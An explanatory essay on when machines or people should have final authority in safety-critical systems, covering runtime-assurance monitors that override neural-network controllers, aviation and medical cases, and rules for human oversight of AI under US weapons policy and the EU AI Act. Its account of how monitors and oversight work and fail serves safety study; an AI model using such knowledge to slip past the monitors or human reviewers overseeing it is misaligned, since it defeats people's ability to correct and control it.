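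This method suits tasks in which a false emergency does no harm. An airline cannot disable an airspeed sensor with passengers on board, and a reactor's owner cannot jam a valve open to test whether the operators notice, so both still depend on simulators. A robotaxi company has more freedom and could send its assistants test requests during quiet hours. It could also stop answering a few empty cars on a closed track to find out what the cars do.

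## When should a machine rather than a person have the last word?

A driver who has stopped watching the road cannot take over in half a second, and no display or training will change that. Bainbridge proposed that if a process can fail within a few seconds and without warning, its makers must give it a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. If they cannot, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

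Her example was a pressurised water reactor. An operator who had been controlling the reactor by hand would be no better prepared, because the earlier readings would have shown no sign of the failure.

Slower failures leave more choice about whether a machine or a person should respond. Bainbridge thought that shutdown should be automatic wherever it is simple and cheap. An operator can shut the process down if it can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. For failures of intermediate speed, operators may be able to "buy time" with responses they have practised until they no longer have to think. This takes frequent sessions in a realistic simulator, and it works only if the training covers every type of failure. If the response needs more actions than a person can make in time, the machine has to do some of them.

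Companies have a motive to avoid concluding that they should not build something. The easiest way to do so is to assume that an operator will react quickly enough, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Staff at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, also had too little time to intervene when the program that sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges began to repeat them on 1 August 2012. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, and an old function on that server no longer kept count of the shares it had already traded. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

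Knight's computers had sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the old function before the market opened, but nobody had designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior employees saw a large position building. Their monitoring program sounded no alarm, did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The technology team had to diagnose the fault while the orders kept going out. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function there too.

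An automatic stop would have been simple, and Knight already had them for some of its other trading strategies. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, an average of $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would probably have stopped the trading within seconds.

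### Switching off or reaching safety

McDermid calls this kind of protection an "automated off switch" in an article for the University of York. His example also comes from the stock market, where computers suspend trading in a share if its price leaves a set range. He recommends such a switch where people cannot intervene in time and stopping does no harm. People still exercise control, but earlier, when they decide whether to let the system operate. Before deciding, they need evidence that the switch will detect dangerous behaviour in every situation of use and act fast enough, and that stopping is safe.

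For some systems, stopping is not safe. The guidance units on Ariane 5 shut themselves down as specified, and the rocket broke up. A reactor's fuel goes on producing heat after shutdown and needs cooling. McDermid proposes instead that such systems keep operating until they reach a minimum risk state, the safest condition available when they cannot continue normally. A driverless car might need a few tens of seconds to pull over. A ship might need several days to reach port, unless it can stay where it is and wait for rescue.

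McDermid considers this the hardest arrangement to assure, because engineers must show that the system will keep working safely after part of it has failed. The risk grows with the length of the journey. If the remaining equipment fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, the chance of another failure is less than one in a million during 30 seconds of pulling over, but about 0.7% during three days at sea. The first fault may also have disabled something the system needs, such as the camera that would have found a clear stretch of roadside.

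The system also has to choose the right state. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet. An investigation that Cruise commissioned found that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over. Pulling over is usually sensible after a crash, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

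### How runtime assurance works

An off switch and a move to a minimum risk state both need a way to detect danger and a way to respond to it. Runtime assurance is a general method for adding these to a system that is too complex to verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains several versions, of which the Simplex architecture is the easiest to follow. It has a complex controller for normal operation, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

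Engineers first write down the limits that the system must never cross, for example that a car must not hit a wall. Checking whether the car is within the limits now is not enough because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph has not hit anything yet but cannot stop in time. Engineers therefore work out a smaller set of conditions, which *Certified Control* (2021) calls the recovery region, from which the backup controller can always keep the system within its limits. As the car drives, the monitor checks each command from the complex controller. If a command would take the car out of the recovery region, the monitor rejects it and the backup takes over.

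Suppose the backup can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the monitor checks ten times a second. At speed v, the car needs

v² / (2 × 8) metres

to stop, which is 56.25 metres at 30 metres per second (67 mph). The car is 60 metres from a wall and the complex controller asks to hold its speed. A tenth of a second later, the car will be 57 metres away and still able to stop, so the monitor allows it. If the controller then asks for the same again, the car would be 54 metres away, which is too close. The backup brakes at 57 metres and stops the car 75 centimetres from the wall.

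The car starts in a position from which it can stop. In each cycle, the monitor either allows a command that leaves the car able to stop, or brakes while the car can still stop. So the car never hits the wall, whatever the complex controller does.

The argument holds for any complex controller, even a neural network with a billion weights. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the backup and the switch. Hobbs and colleagues note that this work gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't need to repeat it after an update. This is a considerable advantage because even a modest doubt about an update can require millions of miles of further road tests.

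A reliable guard (the monitor and backup together) also reduces the testing needed, as a reliable operator does. Suppose the complex controller gets into danger less than once in 1,000 hours and the guard fails in fewer than one emergency in 10,000. Accidents then happen less than once in 10 million hours. Showing this at 95% confidence would take 30 million failure-free hours for the whole system, but testing each part separately to the same confidence would take about 3,000 hours for the controller and 30,000 simulated emergencies for the guard. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller. A poor one would trigger the backup often, and the backup could fail each time.

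The guarantee also depends on the assumed braking rate. If the road is wet and the car can slow down at only 4 metres per second squared, it will hit the wall at 47 mph. Engineers could always assume the lower rate, but then the backup would often brake unnecessarily on a dry road. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the monitor and backup must run in every cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either can remove the protection.

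The backup does not always need to be verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the proof that the backup is safe with checks during operation, so the backup can itself be a neural network. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16 fighters from colliding even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

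### Automatic recovery in the F-16

Many F-16s have a form of runtime assurance in which the pilot is the complex controller. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe how his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, told him three times to recover, at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. The cockpit warning also sounded, but he was unconscious and could not respond.

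The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

Auto GCAS uses navigation data, a model of the aircraft's performance and a digital map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It acts at the last instant, and the pilot can override it. Air Combat Command, the US Air Force command responsible for fighters, lists among the system's design requirements that it should activate only when needed to prevent a collision with the ground. This restraint matters because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would soon turn off a system that kept interrupting them. Waiting also gives the pilot time to act first,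 so the system rarely intervenes against a pilot who knows what he is doing. But acting so late leaves little margin for an error in the map.

Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). The Air Force Research Laboratory claims in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can prevent 98% of these crashes. The laboratory helped develop the system, so this figure deserves some caution. Lockheed Martin, which also helped develop it, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. Counting a save requires judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the navy will now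 install the system on its fighters.

### When the protection shares the fault

Auto GCAS does not depend on the pilot's senses, so it can work when they fail. The Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine, shows what can happen without that independence. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died as a result. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

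The Therac-25 treated patients either with a weak beam of electrons or with X-rays, which it made by firing a much stronger beam at a metal target. The great danger was that the strong beam could hit a patient without the target in place. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer dropped them on the Therac-25 and relied on software.

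At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The machine was still setting its magnets, which took about eight seconds, so the screen showed the new choice but the machine did not change all its settings. The patient received an estimated radiation dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of 180. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the dose had been too low. The operator, who was used to minor faults, pressed the key to proceed, which gave the patient another dose.

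The Therac-20's software later turned out to contain the same error. There, it blew fuses but injured no one, because the machine's separate protection cut off the beam. Few accident investigations offer a comparison this close to a controlled one. The manufacturer eventually added independent hardware to the Therac-25 that could shut off the beam.

A separate guard for a driverless car is much harder to build, because it has to perceive the road. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast the car with an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a set area, where an ordinary navigation system can check its position. If the car's guard relies on the main system's picture of the road, it will miss any pedestrian the main system misses. A simple emergency brake with its own sensor avoids this problem but covers only some dangers. In tests Bloomfield and Rushby cite, such brakes prevented some rear-end collisions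 but no sideways collisions at junctions. A guard that recognised more dangers would probably need machine learning, and engineers could not fully verify it.

One proposal is to combine safeguards, as nuclear plants do. A plant has a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that steps in when readings drift towards a boundary, and a shutdown system that is assured to the highest standard. The limitation system is not reliable enough to guarantee safety, but it makes emergency shutdowns rarer. A car could likewise have a learned safety system that brakes gently and early, with a simple emergency brake as backup. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) goes further and proposes that the learned and safety-related parts of a perception system cooperate. This might avoid needless braking, but engineers would then have to show that an error cannot pass from one part to the other.

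### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were on converging paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). Each aircraft's TCAS equipment measures the other aircraft's position and coordinates with its equipment, so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. TCAS only gives instructions, which the pilots have to carry out.

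According to the German accident investigation bureau's (BFU) 2004 report, an air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend, 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and also descended. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

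TCAS had better information than the controller. It updated faster than his radar and had coordinated the two manoeuvres, and he did not know what instructions it had given either crew. He was also working alone at two screens, during maintenance that had disabled part of his own collision warning system.

The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule on whether to follow TCAS or the controller, so it would be unfair to say they simply ignored one. The BFU found that the international and company instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described obeying the controller as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise.

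A clear rule about whether to obey TCAS matters even apart from the quality of its advice. Two aircraft move apart if both crews obey TCAS, but they may well move in the same direction if one crew obeys a person instead, as happened over Überlingen. So pilots who reserve the right to use their own judgement make TCAS less reliable for everyone else. But TCAS also had a weakness, because it did not reverse the Boeing's instruction to descend when the Tupolev descended too. Engineers later improved the reversal logic.

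### Hard limits and soft limits

The longest-running dispute about final authority is over whether an airline pilot should be able to exceed the aircraft's safe limits. Airbus has used hard limits since the A320. In normal operation, the computers prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, stalling the wings or pulling more than 2.5 times the force of gravity, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777. The control wheel resists if the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, but the pilot can bank further by applying more force.

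The best argument for hard limits is that they let a frightened pilot use all of the aircraft's safe performance. If a mountain appears ahead, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick all the way back and the computers will hold the steepest safe climb. Without that protection, the pilot has to judge by feel how close the aircraft is to stalling, and may pull too little and hit the mountain or pull too much and stall. The pilots of Air France 447 stalled their aircraft after losing this protection.

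Boeing's side can answer that designers cannot foresee every emergency, so a pilot should be able to overstress the aircraft to save it. In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 rolled over after an engine lost power and fell about 30,000 feet towards the Pacific. The crew pulled out at around five times the force of gravity, twice what Airbus's limit would have allowed. The aircraft was damaged but landed safely. The example is strong, but supporters of hard limits can reply that an Airbus would probably have prevented such a steep bank.

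The ditching of US Airways flight 1549 in the Hudson River in 2009, which everyone aboard survived, is evidence both for and against giving the machine the last word. According to the NTSB's 2010 report, the A320's protection software let the captain pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. But the software also weakened his commands in the last seconds, so the nose did not rise as far as it could have.

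Hard limits are most dangerous when the sensors are wrong. On Qantas 72, a false reading caused the protection to push the nose down, and for about two seconds the captain's stick had no effect. A Lufthansa A321 had a longer-lasting problem in November 2014, when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in the same position during a climb. The computers used the two that agreed, rejected the third, which was right, and lowered the nose. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent. They later switched off one of the units that supplied the air data, which disabled the protection.

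Even Airbus's pilots can get round the limits, though it takes knowledge and time. This seems better than either a limit that anyone can push through in a panic or one that nobody can override, such as the lock-out at Warsaw. With a deliberate override, such as a separate switch, a crew is unlikely to defeat the protection by reflex but can turn it off once they understand that it is faulty. Pilots have to know about the switch and practise using it. It still does not help against a false command that does its damage within a second or two, so designers should also limit how far and how long a protection can move the controls based on only one kind of sensor.

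It is difficult to tell whether hard or soft limits save more lives. A comparison would have to count how often a hard limit harms people whom a pilot could have saved, and how often a pilot would wrongly override a soft one. Both events are rare, and the manufacturers' aircraft differ in many other ways.

### Deciding case by case

The choice should depend first on the time available. If people cannot notice, diagnose, decide and act before the harm occurs, giving them the last word will not prevent it, and Bainbridge's rule applies.

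The answer also depends on whether the system can stop safely. If it can, automatic protection can be simple and engineers can test it thoroughly. If it has to keep flying or driving, the protection must control it well enough to reach safety, and the system may still need a person for situations its designers did not foresee.

A false stop also has a cost. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, H the harm if nobody acts, and C the cost of stopping for nothing. If the only choices are to stop or carry on, stopping is better when

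p × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose only 9% of alarms on a chemical reactor are real, a burst would cost £1 million and a needless shutdown would cost £10,000. Carrying on after an alarm would cost £90,000 on average and stopping would cost £9,100, so the reactor should stop automatically even though most stops will be unnecessary. If there are ten minutes to spare, an operator can check first and avoid many of the false stops. In some systems a false stop can itself kill people, for example by shutting down an aircraft's engines in flight. A false stop may then do as much harm as the danger it is meant to prevent, and the protection should act only if the danger is more likely than not.

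The last consideration is whether the machine or the person has better information at that moment. TCAS had better information over Überlingen, and the captain of Qantas 72 had it once he could see the horizon drop. A designer cannot always tell in advance which will, but can ask which sensors the machine uses, what the person can see without them, and whether either could detect that the other is wrong.

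Some insulin pumps automatically stop delivering insulin for up to two hours if a sensor shows that the patient's blood sugar has fallen too low. This is reasonable because a sleeping patient cannot react, and two hours without insulin does little harm. A patient who is awake and knows that the reading is wrong can restart the pump. Otherwise it restarts by itself after two hours, because going without insulin for too long is also dangerous. In a trial of 247 patients, Bergenstal and colleagues (2013) found that this feature reduced a combined measure of the depth and length of low blood sugar at night by 37.5%, without a significant rise in average blood sugar.

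## What do laws and standards require of human control?

The evidence regulators require for human control varies widely between industries. Makers of medical devices and airliners have to show that people can use the controls safely. The maker of an insulin pump, for example, cannot decide alone how much of the pump's safety should depend on the patient, because a regulator reviews the evidence first. The rules for American weapons and the European Union's AI Act also call for human control, but they specify much less about how to show that it works.

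| | What makers must verify | What makers must validate | What the operator must be able to do | Must anyone show that the operator can do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US medical devices** | The design meets its written requirements | The device suits its intended use | Carry out the tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm | In practice yes, by watching real users |
| **Airliners** | Systems and software meet their safety requirements | The requirements are correct and complete | Perform every cockpit task and intervene when needed | Yes, the manufacturer |
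| **US weapons** | Hardware and software work as specified | The weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Partly, through tests in the field |
| **EU AI Act, high-risk systems** | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The system performs consistently for its intended purpose | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Not explicitly |

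### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires both verification and validation of a medical device's design. Since 2 February 2026, its quality rules have relied on the international standard ISO 13485 instead of the FDA's own text, but both requirements are essentially unchanged.

Under the FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors, manufacturers identify the critical tasks, in which a mistake could cause serious harm, and then watch at least 15 people from each group of users, such as patients and nurses, perform them with the finished design. The participants should resemble real users, receive no more training than real users would, and have time to forget some of it before the test. Manufacturers have to explain each serious error and consider whether a design change would prevent it.

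Testing 15 people is enough to find most of a design's weaknesses, but not to measure how often users fail. If all 15 succeed, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 18% of users would fail. The sessions are also too short to show how carefully a nurse will check a pump's doses after a year in which every dose was right.

In 2021, the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published principles for devices that use AI, under which makers should assess the person and the AI together, not just the model. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 covers the whole life of such a device, including monitoring after sale. Makers can also ask the FDA to authorise future updates in advance by submitting a plan for verifying and validating each one.

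Some software that advises doctors is exempt from these rules. Under a 2016 law, it does not count as a medical device if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and are not meant to rely primarily on them. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, and the FDA revised its interpretation of the exemption in January 2026. Although the exemption depends on doctors being able to check the advice, nobody has to measure how often they do, and the evidence on automation bias gives reason to doubt that they will check it reliably.

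### Aviation

Under American and European rules, an airliner's manufacturer must show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, which usually means a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and that no single fault can cause one. Manufacturers verify the software under DO-178C. Under ARP4754B, industry guidance for whole aircraft systems, they should also validate the requirements by checking that they are correct and complete.

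A separate rule, numbered 25.1302 in both the US and Europe, covers the equipment that pilots use. The manufacturer must show that qualified, properly trained pilots can safely perform all their tasks with it. The automation must behave predictably and allow pilots to intervene. Because pilots make mistakes, the rule also sensibly requires the equipment to help them manage, as far as practicable, the ones that can reasonably be expected.

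A demonstration provides evidence only about the failures it includes. When manufacturers assess how dangerous a failure is, they can rely on assumptions about how pilots will respond, as Boeing did with MCAS on the 737 MAX. In 2020, after two 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed a law ordering an expert review of such assumptions.

These rules are hard to apply to systems that learn from data, because nobody can write complete requirements for them. The AI Act leaves most aircraft to aviation law, so EASA has responded to the Act's high-risk requirements by proposing its own specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). According to Unmanned Airspace, a drone industry news site, the proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team, and includes guidance on human factors. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as independent of specific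 technologies. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. Until the framework becomes part of those rules, it shows what EASA intends to require but does not bind manufacturers.

### Weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must ensure that the weapon's commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its use of force.

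This does not require a person to approve each attack, because an officer can exercise judgement beforehand by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon. Even senior staff have misunderstood this. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a colonel in charge of counter-drone requirements who wrongly believed that the policy in force in 2021 required a human in the decision cycle. An official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the current version of the policy does not prohibit any particular weapon.

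The directive requires verification, validation and realistic trials to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who takes countermeasures. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for further input. The interface must show the system's status, distinguish the operator's actions from the machine's, and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

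Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces receive them. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. This is a good rule because such changes can make the operating assumptions false, as happened when engineers reused Ariane 4's software in Ariane 5.

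US law defines operational testing as testing for use by "typical military users", so these tests should produce some evidence about operators. But neither the law nor the directive sets a numerical limit on how long operators may take to respond or how many errors they may miss.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review because a person supervises them. These include systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles. Such attacks leave a supervisor the least time to think. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both of its crew, after the system misidentified the aircraft as a missile. A British inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire and had been trained to trust the system.

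American policy on autonomous weapons is changing. In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the new text describes a future move from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine describes the future and the official described current practice.

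On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the purpose is to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. In mid-August, the Department of War (formerly Defense) still showed the January 2023 version in its official list, *DoW Issuances*, and it does not appear to have published a replacement by early October.

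CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the revised policy should treat the software that connects sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. The current directive applies only to weapon systems, so a program that only draws up a list of targets may avoid the directive's tests, even if officers approve nearly everything on the list. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wants new definitions but prefers to update the existing ones.

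Others want firmer limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, including the question of who is accountable. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A law would be harder to change than a directive, which the department can rewrite by itself.

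### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies its strictest duties to high-risk systems, which include programs that decide the order in which emergency patients see a doctor. Under Article 9, the company that provides such a program must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and test the system against measures and thresholds it has set in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Together, the two articles cover much of what engineers call verification and validation, though neither article distinguishes between them.

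Article 14 deals with human oversight. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design the system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
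- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

The list covers most of what an operator needs to notice, diagnose, decide and act, but it does not mention time. Suppose a nurse has 20 seconds for each patient the program ranks. The nurse may understand the program, have read a warning about automation bias and sit next to a working stop button, but still not have time to examine a patient before accepting the ranking.

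The duty on awareness of automation bias is also weak, because awareness does not remove the bias. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had at least 20 hours of training in AI and still did worse when given wrong advice.

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between a system's provider and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider builds some safeguards into the system and can leave others to the deployer. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. When a hospital deploys the system, the provider does not control staffing, and the hospital may not know how the provider expected nurses to work with the system. Neither has an explicit duty to measure how many of the system's errors the nurses catch.

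Article 9 can also be read more strictly. It requires tests to ensure that the system meets all the high-risk requirements, including that people can oversee it effectively, and a provider could hardly show that without testing people. This seems the better reading, but no court has yet settled the question. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider assesses its own compliance.

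For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check adds much less if both people see the same blurred photograph and the same suggestion from the computer. National or EU law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

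These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as ranking emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have a draft standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. In October 2025, they took special measures to speed up their late AI standards, aiming to finish them by the end of 2026.

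Manheim and Homewood criticise the Act for assuming that oversight works without clearly defining what it requires, and for leaving standards bodies to define it. A standard that required only a named overseer and a stop button would be easy to meet. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares simple checklists, which may reveal little about whether oversight is effective, with experiments on people, which cost much more and apply only to a particular setting.

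### Rules that assume too much of people

Ben Green made the broadest case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. People do not reliably tell an algorithm's good advice from its bad advice, and telling them to use their own judgement does not give them that ability.

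Green also argues that oversight rules can make matters worse. They give officials a reason to adopt a flawed algorithm, because a person will supposedly catch its errors, and they let officials blame that person for any errors missed. A speaker quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, similarly complains that too many people treat oversight as "a panacea".

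He proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all, and then provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. If it could not, it would have to drop or change the plan. The FDA already requires something close to this of pump makers, so the demand is feasible.

Green was writing about governments' use of algorithms for decisions such as whether to jail someone before trial. An airline pilot has far more training and gets a much clearer sign when something is wrong. But any rule that assigns a supervisor without addressing what that person can see and do has the same weakness.

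In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price make a different criticism, that lawmakers often require a person to be involved without deciding what the person is for. The person might be there to correct errors, take over in an emergency, treat people with dignity, be accountable for the result, slow the process down or keep a job.

These purposes require different people and different working conditions. A nurse who must catch the program's errors needs time and access to the patient. A nurse who explains its decisions kindly may need neither, and one who must keep the queue moving has a reason not to look for errors. If the law does not state the purpose, the hospital can appoint one nurse for all three and will probably achieve only the purpose that is easiest to measure. Crootof and colleagues therefore want the law to state the purpose and to regulate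 the person and machine as one system.

### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the operator of an automated system can absorb blame for the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When something goes wrong, the nearest person gets blamed, even if that person had little control. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447, where public attention focused on the operators although design and training had contributed to both accidents.

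The legal aftermath of the crash in Tempe fits the pattern. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable for Elaine Herzberg's death. In 2020, prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

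The operator bore some blame, but Elish's argument does not depend on her innocence. Uber's decisions about staffing, braking and supervision would have affected any other operator. Punishing one operator for looking away does little to protect other pedestrians if the company keeps the same arrangements.

A human oversight rule can reduce safety if it lets a company pass the blame to its operators, because the company then has less reason to spend money on a better alarm. The solution is to hold the company responsible for whether the oversight works, as well as holding operators responsible for doing their jobs.

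### What the rules are good for

One argument for human oversight, which does not depend on people catching most errors, is that somebody must be accountable, particularly for killing. The June memorandum on military AI keeps commanders responsible at every level. A machine cannot stand trial, and a commander who expects to answer for an attack has a reason to ask whether the weapon is suitable. Accountability works best when the commander really chooses how to use the weapon. A junior operator with a minute to accept or reject a computer's warning is much closer to Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

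Another reply is that people affected by a decision need someone who can hear their case. The EU's data protection law gives people the right to contest certain automated decisions and to have a human intervene. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so a company cannot always avoid the rule by having an employee sign at the end. Reviewing appeals is a more promising task for a person than monitoring, because the reviewer has new evidence from the applicant and usually more time. But an appeal comes too late for a driver or patient who has already been hurt.

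Human involvement can also slow hasty deployment. If every decision needs a qualified person, a company cannot expand faster than it can train people, and errors do less damage before somebody notices them. Crootof and colleagues accept such friction as a legitimate purpose of human involvement. Slowing deployment makes sense for a new system with little operating experience, even if the people approving its decisions catch few of its errors.

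However, requiring a human can also speed up deployment. American software for doctors can avoid FDA review because a doctor checks it, and some weapons avoid senior review because an operator supervises them. For the requirement to slow deployment, regulators would have to demand evidence about the human before relaxing their demands on the machine.

### Does required oversight catch errors?

In a 2025 study, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested one form of human oversight by having about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

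Researchers at the University of Washington found a similar result in 2025, when 528 people chose job candidates with the help of AI recommendations that favoured some racial groups. Participants showed little racial preference without biased advice, but they followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time.

Both studies used simulated decisions about fairness, where an error is hard to see in any single case. An overseer comparing two similar CVs gets no sudden visible sign of a mistake, as a pilot might when the horizon drops. So the results are strong evidence against relying on reviewers to correct a hidden bias, but weaker evidence about pilots or reactor operators.

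The MASAI trial of breast screening is a more favourable example from medicine. It measured how well radiologists and AI performed together, which is what matters to patients, and found that AI support did not make the results worse.

Records of ordinary use are harder to interpret. Anthropic, an AI company, reported in 2026 that users of its programming tool approved 93% of the actions it asked permission to take. This might mean that people were approving without reading, or that the requests they approved were harmless. The approval rate alone is not enough to tell which. A regulator who looked only at how often nurses overrode the program that ranks patients would have the same problem.

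A hospital could test whether nurses catch wrong rankings by adding invented patients, ranked wrongly on purpose, to a training version of the program and counting how many rankings the nurses correct. If they corrected all of about 30, that would support a claim that nurses miss no more than one in ten, as with emergencies in a simulator. The nurses would have to work at their usual speed, with their usual interruptions, and not know which patients were invented.
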